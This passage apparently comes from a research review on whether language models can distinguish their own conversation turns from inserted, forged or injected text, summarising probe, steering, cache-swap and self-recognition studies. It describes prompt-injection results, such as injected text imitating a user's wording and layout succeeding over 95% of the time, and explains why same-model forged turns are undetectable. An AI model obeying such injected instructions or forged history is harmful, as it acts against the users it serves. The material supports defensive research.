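In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) show that a signal a probe can read can differ greatly from one that affects a model's behaviour. They gave models user messages containing a command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", and asked them either to execute it or to summarise it as a note. Their probe separated the two uses with an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen command to execute above a randomly chosen command to summarise, so 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given only features such as quotation marks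 and length scored 0.51, so those features don't explain the probe's result.

The probe could already detect the difference in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B. But when the researchers shifted the model's activations along the corresponding direction in layers 8 to 16, its choice of tool never changed. The same kind of shift in layers 18 to 22 changed between 82% and 98% of choices. A high probe score in one layer therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the information there.

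Yu and colleagues report a score of 0.92 on whether the model was meant to carry out a command. Every command in that test was in a user message, so the score doesn't show whether a model can identify who wrote something. Their edits do support the view that such signals affect the model's behavior. Reducing the signal at layer 24 lowered the attack success rate on a controlled set from 46% to 26%, with no loss on ordinary tasks.

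A second test of the role probes gave weaker results. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained them on a Qwen and a Gemma model and used the system score as a sign of prompt injection. In what the paper calls an exploratory test, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, which is better than guessing but far from the clear separation in the tomato conversation.

### Misreading a role or disobeying it

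An agent that obeys a command in a web page may have mistaken it for the user's, or it may have recognized from the tag that the text came from a tool and obeyed anyway. Its actions look the same in both cases.

The simplest way to separate confusion about the speaker from disobedience is to ask the model who said what. Edelman and colleagues asked models to name the sender of a particular passage in controlled conversations. In some, the wording was misleading but nothing imitated a role marker. In others, the text was random, so its style gave no clues and only the imitation markers were misleading. Every model often named the wrong sender in both kinds of test. The models had no instructions to disobey, so disobedience can't explain these errors.

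Some models were misled more by the apparent layout of the conversation and others by the wording, which qualifies the claim by Ye and colleagues that style dominates. A pasted turn may therefore mislead one model mainly through the label "Assistant:" and another mainly through a convincing tone.

In simulated office tasks, Edelman and colleagues also compared how often models carried out requests from the real user and the same requests hidden in tool output that imitated a user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the user's requests and 29.7% of the hidden ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%.

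These figures alone can't show whether models misread the role or recognize the tool tag and ignore it. Misreading is likelier if models reject plain commands from tools but accept ones that look like a user's. Recent models do usually reject plain commands. In the agent test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. The comparison is indirect because the two teams used different tasks and mostly different models.

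### Larger and newer models

Ye and colleagues probed models with 20 to 120 billion weights and left larger ones to future work. Outside researchers can't probe closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.4 because they have no access to the models' internal numbers, so they can only test behaviour.

Newer models still make this mistake in tests. In a second test environment, Edelman and colleagues drew the user's real tasks and the injected ones from the same pool, so the injected tasks were no more suspicious than the real ones. Text that imitated both the wording and the layout of a user's message succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Nothing filtered or altered the injected text, so success rates could be lower in applications that do this.

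Ye and colleagues argue that ordinary injections rarely succeed against recent models because the models have memorized what known attacks look like, not because they have learned to use the tags. They cite studies in which skilled people who kept adjusting their attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against late-2025 models that had almost perfect scores on standard tests.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how training can produce this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give system messages priority over user messages. To test it, they added a sentence telling the model to ignore its restrictions, either in the user message or in the system message, where it should have carried more authority. Fine-tuning barely changed the refusal rate when the sentence was in the user message (100% before, 99.8% after), but raised it from 74% to 99.2% when the sentence was in the system message.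 The training had made the model's refusals depend more on the sentence itself and less on which message contained it. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the test had only 50 prompts.

Edelman and colleagues found that teaching a small model, trained on artificial data, to resist misleading content made it more vulnerable to misleading layout. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B in the same way, it remained vulnerable to attacks that imitate the layout.

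"Memory" may still be too narrow a word. These results show that the defences don't depend firmly on the tags, but a model could make some use of the tags while generally treating odd requests with caution, and that combination would stop most ordinary injections too. Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist text that posed as their own reasoning. The models seemed to do this by treating anything that reads like their reasoning as suspect, which can include their real reasoning.

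## How could a model recognise its own writing at all?

The tags around an inserted turn are real, so even a model that read tags perfectly would have to judge the turn by its words. The words can offer two kinds of evidence. One is predictability, since a reply the model wrote will mostly consist of words to which it assigns high probability. The other is whether the reply fits what the model was about to say when the user's message ended. If the model was about to recommend jasmine tea and the recorded reply recommends beer, the mismatch is some evidence that the model didn't write the reply, even if the style is right.

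### Adding up the evidence

In the earlier example, the model answers "Tea" 80% of the time and "Coffee" 20%, while a developer who types the reply picks each half the time. The model is therefore 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely as the developer to produce "Tea", and 0.4 times as likely to produce "Coffee". Over several tokens these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood ratio:

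Λ = Σᵢ ln [ p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) / q(xᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

Here p is the probability the model gives each token of the reply, and q is the probability the other writer gives it. A positive total is evidence that the model wrote the reply, and a negative total is evidence that the other writer did. A total of 4.6 nats means the model is about 100 times as likely as the other writer to produce the reply, because e^4.6 is about 100.

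"Tea" adds 0.47 nats of evidence that the model is the writer, and "Coffee" subtracts 0.92. If the model is the writer, it produces "Tea" with probability 0.8 and "Coffee" with probability 0.2, so each token adds an average of 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 nats. This average is the divergence D between the two writers.

Suppose genuine and forged replies are equally common, and a judge reads a reply one token at a time until one writer is 99 times as likely as the other. The judge will then be wrong about 1% of the time. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the judge has to read about 4.6 / D tokens.

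| Divergence D, in nats per token | Tokens needed on average for a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.19 (tea or coffee) | 24 |
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 460 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A judge who has to decide after a fixed number of tokens needs roughly 11 / D of them when D is small. That is more than twice as many as a judge needs when free to stop once the evidence is strong enough, because the evidence in some replies favours the wrong answer for a while.

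The calculation assumes that every token is an independent choice, which isn't true of real text. After "The capital of France is", nearly every writer continues with "Paris", so that token provides almost no evidence of who wrote the text. Most of the evidence comes from the few places where writers differ, such as how they open a reply or which example they use, and one such choice may determine the next twenty words.

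The calculation also assumes that the judge knows q. A model can compute its own probabilities, but it rarely knows whether the other writer would be a person, a different model or an older version of itself. Without q, high predictability is only weak evidence that the model wrote the text. The words of "Happy Birthday", for example, are very predictable to a language model no matter who types them.

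A rougher test, which doesn't need q, compares the average surprisal of the tokens with the entropy of the model's predictions. The surprisal of a token is −ln p, so it is high for unexpected tokens. The entropy of a prediction is its expected surprisal, H = −Σ p ln p. If the sampler follows the model's probabilities, the surprisal of the model's own tokens will on average equal the entropy. In the tea example, the entropy is 0.50 nats, and the developer's choices have an average surprisal of 0.92 nats, which is too high. But a developer who always types "Tea" would average only 0.22 nats, so their text would seem more typical of the model than the model's own output.

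### Small edits and borrowed text

A one-word edit can leave almost no evidence. Say a genuine reply recommends steeping the tea for three minutes, and a developer changes "three" to "four". If the model assigned "three" a probability of 40% and "four" 30%, the edit raises the surprisal at that position from 0.9 to 1.2 nats, and all the other words are still the model's own. The judge also doesn't know which word, if any, was changed, and a long genuine reply will contain plenty of words less likely than "four".

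An absurd edit is much easier to catch. Suppose the model gives the word "trumpets" one chance in a million, and the forger picks at random from a list of fifty words that includes it. The forger is then 20,000 times as likely as the model to produce "trumpets", so a single token is enough to catch the edit.

Fake turns written by the same model are the hardest to detect. If a developer asks the model the same question in another window and pastes the answer in as a prior turn, p equals q at every token, so D is zero.

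### Lower entropy on the model's own text

Evidence in the words only helps if the model computes something from it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that it does. They start from the fact that a base model, which has only learned to predict general text, never reads its own output during training and so gains nothing from recognising it, whereas a chat model is trained on text it writes and then reads, so recognising that text could help it.

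The measure was the entropy of the model's predictions as it read a text. When Llama 3.1 70B read its own chat replies, the median was 0.02 nats, roughly the entropy of giving one token a 99.7% probability and another 0.3%. On web text, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about six tokens. However, chat replies differ from web pages in subject and format as well as authorship.

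A second test kept the subject and format the same. Llama and four other chat models (Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B) answered the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee. Each model then read all five sets of answers under assistant tags. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. This counts against the explanation that Llama simply writes plainer text than the others, because then all five models should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on its chat version's answers as on the other models' answers.

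Llama's advantage on its own text was largest under assistant tags, but it also appeared under user tags and with no tags. Text in the model's own style can therefore affect its predictions even when pasted into a user's message.

G. and Lindsey also told all five models to write as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. When Llama read text it had written in various characters, its entropy was lowest when it read in the same character it had written in, and the lowest of these matched cases was the ordinary assistant. This suggests that the effect comes partly from familiarity with the assistant's voice, which gets far more training than a pirate's.

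### Model size and training stage

In a comparison of eleven chat models, the effect grew with model size. At about 2 billion weights, models were no more confident on their own text than on other models' text. At about 70 billion, their entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text. According to the paper's abstract, a model's entropy on its own text is a third to a quarter of its entropy on other text "across model families and size classes", which doesn't fit the result for the smallest models. The entropy gap can't be used as D in the calculation above, because it measures how the model's confidence changes, not how much two writers differ.

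To find out when the effect appears during training, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with copies available from each stage.

| Stage | What the training uses | Entropy on its own text under assistant tags | Entropy on its own text under user tags or no tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | General text | About the same as on other models' text | About the same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example replies to imitate | Lower | Higher |
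| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse replies | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model's own attempts, scored by a program | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

The second and third stages are the surprising ones, because they train the model on text it didn't produce during that training. A model can thus learn to treat its own writing differently without having been trained on it. G. and Lindsey suggest that a feedback loop may be responsible, though they say they don't have a complete explanation. In their account, training on assistant replies makes the model more confident when it writes as the assistant, so its own replies contain few surprises, and text with few surprises makes its next predictions even more confident.

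### How surprise changes the model's confidence

To test the last step in that loop, they first let the base version of Llama continue web text at different temperatures. Temperature is a sampler setting, and a low value makes the sampler favour the most likely tokens. As the text grew longer, the model's entropy fell at low temperatures and rose at a high temperature. A link between surprise and confidence therefore exists before any chat training.

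They then held the context fixed and changed only the next token. In one example, they compared the model's top choice, "were", with the less likely "lived" and "built". If H is the entropy before the new token, S the token's surprisal and H′ the entropy afterwards, the results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar in chats and on web pages, so a token that was more surprising than expected made the next prediction less certain in both. The intercept β, which is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected, was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chats. The chat model therefore grew more confident even when the token was not unusually predictable. However, all the chat measurements were at the first token of a reply, which may complicate this result. A model may be especially unsure how to begin, and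 any first word would resolve that uncertainty.

G. and Lindsey tested whether the model uses an internal record of surprise, since a correlation between surprise and later confidence doesn't show that it does. They grouped the model's internal numbers by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. They then ran the model on new text and pushed its internal numbers towards one of these averages, a technique called steering. Steering towards "high surprise" raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards "low surprise" lowered it. The text was the same in each case, so the internal record of surprise affects the model's confidence.

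Researchers also tried steering the model's internal record of its own entropy, which they could read just as easily. Steering it across its full range, almost a nat, changed the output by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. As with the probes in the previous section, being able to read a signal doesn't necessarily mean the model uses it.

Another of their measurements bears more directly on authorship. They gave the same Llama chat model conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by itself or by a small Qwen model. The directions in its activations that encoded surprise and entropy were almost unrelated in the two cases, so something in the network differs strongly between its own turns and another model's. But that doesn't mean it could recognise a skilled imitation, since the Qwen model wasn't imitating Llama.

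### What the model was about to say

The second kind of evidence requires the model to have settled on something before it starts its reply. G. and Lindsey tested this with eight pairs of questions. One question in each pair was open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. Across 50 sampled answers to each open question, the chat model covered fewer topics than the base model in all eight cases. The chat model had apparently more or less chosen its topic before writing the first word.

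The researchers then started the model's answer with "Haggis is". This was the model's own opening when the question was about haggis, but it would usually conflict with the food the model was about to pick when the question was open. In all eight topics, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open question. One sentence in the body of the paper states the reverse, but the abstract, chart caption and discussion all report that the conflicting opening raises entropy. The base model showed the opposite pattern, which counts against the explanation that an open question leaves more uncertainty whatever the opening.

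Entropy shows that a model reacts to such an opening, but not whether it can report one. In the next experiment, a system message told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the question, look for signs of prefilling in its answer, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

To find out what the verdict depended on, G. and Lindsey edited the key-value cache, the stored numbers that later tokens draw on. When the model had answered the open question without a prefill, for example by writing about apples, they replaced the cached numbers for the user's question with those from the haggis question and left those for the answer unchanged. The model then reported a prefill that had never happened. They could produce this false alarm in all eight topics, although the best moment to make the swap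 varied. Making it at the first token of the answer worked in five.

They also ran the test in reverse. They prefilled the answer to the open question with "Haggis is", which the model normally reported as prefilled, and then swapped in the cached numbers from the haggis question. This made the prefill look like what the model had been about to say. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered a report, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was 56% to 99% before the swap, and afterwards it was below 1% in four topics and 16% in the fifth, chemical elements.

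The swap changed the model's verdict even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The answer's wording was fixed by then, so style alone can't explain the change. The model's own explanations can be misleading. In one sample transcript, it cited style to justify its verdict, calling a phrase "slightly more elaborate than my typical language."

G. and Lindsey had expected the internal record of surprise to drive these reports too. They split the effect of the swap into a part along the surprise and entropy directions and a part outside them. The part along those directions didn't change the verdict on its own, and the other part reproduced the whole effect. So one mechanism changes the model's confidence while it reads, and another determines its answer when someone asks whether it wrote the text. A model could react to somebody else's words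 without being able to report that they aren't its own. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether predictability drives a model's judgements of authorship.

The experiment used only one model, well behind today's best, on eight short questions, and its instructions told the model to look for prefills. Nobody has shown that the same comparison happens in a long conversation without such a warning.

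### When a plan gives the wrong answer

The cache swap creates a combination of numbers that can't arise in an ordinary chat. There, if a forger types what the model was about to write, the text will match the model's plan, just as a typed "Tea." did.

A genuine reply can fail to match the model's predictions. If the model gives haggis a 1% chance, the sampler will still pick haggis about once in a hundred conversations, and that reply will then be improbable under the model that wrote it. Private reasoning could cause the same problem if it changes the model's answer and is then left out of the next turn.

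Plans are more useful than style for detecting text borrowed from another chat. If a developer copies the jasmine recommendation from the lemon-cake chat into a chat about curry, the style still matches because the model wrote it. But if the model would have suggested something else with curry, the recommendation conflicts with its plan.

### Disowning an out-of-place word

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had run a related experiment on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1 (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). He showed each model a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked which word came to mind. He entered a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Lindsey calls the word a prefill, but it was a finished message under assistant tags by the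 time the user asked about it, so it was an inserted turn.

The models usually disowned the word. Lindsey tested whether they did so by rereading the text or by using what they had computed before the reply. He planted the word in those earlier computations. He recorded a model's internal numbers for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. He then added the pattern to the model's internal numbers while it read the sentence, without changing the text of the conversation.

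After this change, the models more often claimed they had meant to say "bread". Opus 4.1 also made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one case, it then backed away from that reason as too bizarre. Lindsey still counted this response as claiming the word, because the model had at first said it was intentional.

Several controls narrow down the cause. Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentence and word, planting the pattern at five strengths and in many layers.

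- Planting an unrelated word served as a baseline. The right word reduced denials by more, so the mere presence of a disturbance wasn't responsible.
- Planting the right word after the reply, while the model read the user's question about it, had no similar effect.
- The model could still copy out the sentence when asked, so the planted pattern hadn't simply overwritten it.

The effect was strongest a little over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. Opus 4 and 4.1 changed their answers most, and many other models changed theirs to some extent. These comparisons use the best layer and strength for each model, so they show how far planting can change the answers rather than its effect at a typical setting.

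The result is good evidence that a Claude model's answer depends on more than the visible words, but weaker evidence that the model looks up a stored intention. Lindsey points out that the model could recompute what it would have said, consult its earlier prediction, or do one of many things in between. Planting "bread" at the sentence changes every later computation that draws on those positions, so a model that worked out afresh which word the sentence suggests would also lean towards "bread".

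The experiment also included no genuine replies, since every trial used a word that somebody else had chosen, so it could not measure how often models mistake their own writing for an accident. A model that called everything an accident would have had a perfect score before the planting, and the user's question suggests that answer. The words were absurd enough for any reader to suspect them. Other experiments have directly tested whether models detect more plausible changes to their history.

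### Direct access or inference

Lindsey describes his results as a limited and unreliable form of introspection. The strongest challenge to that description concerns another experiment in the paper, on injected thoughts. A researcher tells the model that he can plant thoughts in its network and will do so in half the trials, then asks whether it notices one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time, and it never claimed to notice one in 100 trials where nothing was planted.

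Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a planted thought in 4% to 54% of coherent responses and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported one when nothing had been planted. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

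Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. The models seem to name the concept correctly later, when the planted pattern pushes them towards talking about it. In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped planting the pattern before Qwen began its response, it reported a thought roughly as often as before, but mentioned the right concept less often in most of the layers they tested.

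One of their experiments changed the model's scripted reply to the researcher's explanation from "Ok." to the concept itself, such as "Bread." When no concept was injected, neither model ever reported an injected thought, even though the transcript showed it saying "Bread." for no apparent reason. When the concept was also injected, the odd word helped both models name the thought more than it helped them notice it. For Qwen, the largest gains were 18 percentage points in naming and 11 in noticing. The models seem to have taken the name from the transcript. The researchers didn't ask the models who had written the word, so this doesn't show that they would have accepted it as their own.

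The findings don't apply directly to Lindsey's prefill experiment. A detector that responds only to oddness can't explain why planting "bread" made Claude accept "bread" while planting an unrelated word had less effect. That difference requires some comparison of content, like the one in Llama's cache tests. Lindsey also found that the two experiments depended on different layers in Opus 4.1, so they probably involve different mechanisms.

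An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper, titled *Dissociating direct access from inference in AI introspection*, went further and argued that the models had direct access to their internal states in some layers, because they reported planted thoughts more often when asked about themselves than when asked about another model in a transcript. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in this conclusion. The questions about another model came in a much longer prompt, and when they put a question about the model itself into an equally long prompt, reports fell to a similar level. A shorter prompt about another model restored part of the difference, but it relied on an unfamiliar role name.

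The researchers' other checks also call for caution, because they show that tampering makes a model more willing to agree with strange claims. At one setting, after the researchers had planted an unrelated concept, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it could feel its hands and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for real planted thoughts in the same layer.

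Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model might notice any irregularity, whether in the text or in its internal numbers. They added a third kind of trial, in which they tampered with the prompt but not the internal numbers. Three open models could not reliably tell this from tampering with the internal numbers. They also re-examined studies in which models had to predict labels derived from their own internal numbers. A simple classifier that saw only the input did equally well, so those studies hadn't shown that the models were introspecting.

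Detecting that something is odd would be enough to catch "bread" in Lindsey's experiment. But the same method would also flag strange user messages and unlikely words picked by the sampler, and it would miss fake turns that read naturally.

Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for introspection. They reserve the word for a separate process that monitors the one producing the answer. Dependence on internal numbers isn't enough, because every answer a model gives depends on them, even a judgement that a film review is positive. They also argue that questions and answers alone can't reveal such a monitoring process. The cache tests on Llama come closer, because they locate the information that a verdict depends on, but they don't show whether the model treats that information as its own plan or as a good guess about what an assistant would say next.

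In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a more practical standard, under which a process counts as introspection if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own sampling temperature and found that the answers could meet a looser definition of introspection but not this one.

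By that standard, it matters what the outsider has access to. An outsider with only the transcript can spot "bread" as a strange answer but can't compute how likely the model was to recommend jasmine tea. If the outsider also has a copy of the model, they can run it over the conversation once and get the exact probability of every token. The model has no built-in way to read those probabilities and add them up, so an outsider with a copy may well do better on the predictability test.

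## Can models say who wrote what when nothing has been forged?

A model that can't tell its own words from other people's in unforged text is unlikely to detect a forged history. Researchers have mostly tested this outside conversations, by showing a model a finished text and asking whether the model wrote it. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own news summaries from human ones. That same year, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability. Lindsey recounts that models in their tests chose whichever answer they judged best.

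### Ten models judging one another's texts

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts. In one task it had to say whether it had written each text, and in the other, pick the author from a list of the ten models.

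On the yes-or-no task, a model could score 90% by always answering "no", because the other nine models had written nine tenths of the texts. The ten models averaged below that, at 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and much of what they got right came from answering "no". GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never said they had written a text, while Gemini said it had written most of the long ones. The lowest score on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% a model would get by always answering "yes".

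A score below 90% doesn't prove that a model has no ability, though. Suppose a model recognises 70 of its own 100 texts and wrongly claims 270 of the other 900. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 70%, and guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 50%. Bai and colleagues also report F1, a score that combines the share of its own texts a model claims with the share of its claims that are right. This model would have an F1 of 32%, and a model that claimed everything would have 18%. None of the ten models tested reached 30%, so they may have some ability, but not a strong one.

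The models did no better at naming the author, getting it right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, where guessing gives 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model for 94% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although those models had written only 40% of them. At most five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author.

Some of these errors had little to do with recognising a text. GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" on the list because it thought that model didn't exist yet. Another time it leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". A model that reasons this way will deny writing its own texts even if its internal numbers differ between those texts and others. The models whose reasoning Bai and colleagues could read also tended to credit good writing to GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. GPT-5 once attributed a text to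 Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used that phrase more than any other model.

### Pairs, single texts and role tags

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, varied the form of the test to find out why studies disagree. They had 21 models answer 250 prompts for article summaries, code, general chat replies and answers to sensitive questions. In some tests, a model read two answers to the same prompt and had to pick its own. In others, it read one answer and had to accept or reject it as its own. The answers appeared either in a user's message, like a pasted turn, or under assistant tags, as if the model had just given them.

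The team ran every test twice, swapping the order of the answers or the meaning of the response codes. In the single-answer tests they gave the model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. They also estimated how each model would do against an equally strong writer, measuring strength by score on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies.

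| What the model reads | Where the text stands | Average accuracy against an equally strong writer | Models above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | User's message | 59.9% | 21 of 23 |
| One answer | User's message | 54.0% | 19 of 23 |
| Two answers | Assistant tags | 59.8% | 12 of 12 |
| One answer | Assistant tags | 51.6% | 8 of 12 |

(The counts treat a model with and without reasoning as two models.)

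The test in the last row most closely resembles an inserted turn. The user told the model there was a 50% chance that someone had replaced its previous answer, then asked whether the answer was the original. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, at 54.4%. The same model scored 79.2% when choosing between two answers under assistant tags.

The researchers generated the models' own answers beforehand, so they inserted those too. But when a single answer follows its original system message and prompt, the model receives the same tokens as in a genuine conversation.

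A model shown two answers has twice as much text to read, and it only has to pick the one more like its own writing, without deciding how much likeness is enough. Someone who asks a model about a suspicious turn can rarely show it the true reply as well, so the figures for single answers are more relevant.

Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help the three models tested with and without it. When a user's message contained two answers, reasoning raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 56.0% to 64.8%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's from 72.2% to 66.7% and Qwen 3 80B's from 78.4% to 72.1%.

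*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that models struggle to tell who wrote a text shown on its own. Three models with about eight billion weights averaged between 39% and 49%, although a method that read authorship from their final layer raised this to between 66% and 88%. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports signals of authorship in nearly every layer. But Zhou and colleagues built their method from labelled examples of both writers, which a model doesn't get when someone just asks it a question.

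### Claiming the better text

Models tend to identify whichever text they rate higher as their own. Davidson's team observed this tendency, and St. Amand and colleagues confirmed it and named it the quality heuristic. It makes a strong model appear good at recognising its own text, because its answer is usually the better one, and it makes a weak model do worse than chance.

When a user's message contained two answers, the judge's accuracy at picking its own rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Arena points it scored above the other writer. An average model would therefore pick its own answer about 75% of the time against a writer 100 points weaker, and about 45% against one 100 points stronger.

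The team then asked the models which answer was better instead of which was their own. Models that preferred their own text more often also tended to recognise it more often. When models read two answers, preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of prompt. When they read only one, it accounted for 4% to 75%.

The heuristic probably isn't the whole explanation, because the figures in the table already allow for differences in strength and most are still above 50%. But that adjustment is rough, since an Arena score reflects a model's general popularity, not the quality of a particular summary. St. Amand and colleagues tried keeping only pairs of models within 20 Arena points of each other, but too few cases remained to settle the matter. They also didn't control for the length or correctness of the answers, and earlier work on Llama 3 8B had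 found that recognition dropped when the texts were similar in length.

A model that uses this rule on its own chat history would detect a clumsy forgery but miss a well-written one. It would also tend to classify its own mistakes as text it didn't write. If agents do the same, they may attribute the successful steps in a transcript to themselves but not the failed ones.

### What fine-tuning changed

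St. Amand and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models to recognise their own text, using about a hundred examples at a time, and tested them in formats not covered in training. After training on chat replies, Qwen 3 30B gained 50 to 56 percentage points when shown two answers and 13 to 20 points when shown one. Llama 3.1 8B gained 4 to 13 points across the four formats. GPT-OSS 20B hardly changed, with results ranging from 5 points lower to 7 points higher.

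Qwen's largest gain, 56 points, is less impressive than it looks because Qwen must have started at 44% or below. Before training, it was picking the other model's text more often than its own, and part of what it learned may have been to stop doing that.

The team then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. This raised its score for claiming Qwen's text by an average of 23 points in each user-message format, but made little difference under assistant tags. This kind of training evidently teaches a model to label a style "mine" whether or not the style is its own.

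The training also changed how the models judged quality. When GPT-OSS 20B ranked answers from several models, it put its own answers 0.76 places higher on average after training on its own text, and Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher after training on Qwen's text. Llama, however, mostly ranked its own answers lower after training. A developer who trains a model to recognise its own turns may therefore also make it a more biased judge.

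### Why earlier studies disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Panickssery and colleagues got their clearest result when the comparison text was human. Laine and colleagues, who also reported success, asked models to pick their own text from a pair in which a person had written the other. Davidson's team and Bai's team compared models' text only with text from other models, which is harder to tell apart because chat models share much of their training data and often write alike. Both teams also ran tests with more than two options, which are harder than tests with two.

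St. Amand and colleagues conclude that each result holds for the test that produced it. In their experiments, results depended on the number of texts, the type of prompt and, to a lesser extent, the tags. They didn't include human writing, so that part of the explanation relies on comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 succeeded with single texts too, so whether a model sees one text or two can't be the whole explanation.

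### Words from a real conversation

A chat history gives a model evidence about who wrote what that an isolated text doesn't, because it includes what the user typed. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models use this evidence. The study adapted a psychological test of reality monitoring, a person's ability to tell things they perceived from things they imagined, for six open models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion weights, a variant of each that Google had trained to run at lower numerical precision, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

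Each trial used a pair of words. In some trials, the user supplied both words, such as "lemon" and "cake", and the model had to copy the second. In others, the user supplied the first word and a blank, and the model had to generate the second. The model then had to label the second word "external" if the user had supplied it or "internal" if the model had generated it.

In the first experiment, this question came either in the same reply or two turns later. Every model identified all of its own words correctly. This is limited evidence that models can recognize their own words, because the blank was nearby in the text and a model that always answered "internal" would have had the same score.

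Results on supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3 70B got 94.4% right when it did everything in one reply and 100% when it worked over several turns. Many of the other models' errors began when they failed to copy the supplied word. In the one-reply version, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word in 63% of trials, and a model that calls such a word its own isn't entirely wrong. It judged the source correctly in all 53 trials where it had copied the word. Over several turns it copied far more accurately but gave the right source for only 53.5% of the copied words.

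In the second experiment, the model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs. The user then gave only the first word of each pair and asked where the second came from. Ranjan and colleagues use "delay" for the extra text this put between a pair and its question, though the passage of time itself removes nothing from a model's context. A person with the transcript could have answered every question correctly by checking the pair for a blank.

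| | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models called 38% of their own words "internal" and 24% of the supplied words "internal". They mostly answered "external" whether or not it was true. One Gemma variant was wrong about all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. The reversal between the two experiments is therefore largely a change in the models' default answer.

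To separate ability from bias, Ranjan and colleagues used a measure called d′, which is zero when a model calls its own words and supplied words "internal" equally often. Without feedback, most models scored near zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.0 on the shorter lists and 1.6 on the longer ones. An unbiased judge with those scores would be right about 84% and 79% of the time.

### Feedback and confidence

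In half of the conversations, a message after each answer told the model whether it had been right. Across the six models, this feedback removed the bias towards "external" but did not raise balanced accuracy. That is surprising, because the feedback during the first phase also named the type of pair. After a supplied word, for instance, the message described the trial as "a perceived trial type", so the conversation gave the answer to the later question almost explicitly. Feedback also made copying worse and nearly quadrupled the odds that a model would write the wrong word.

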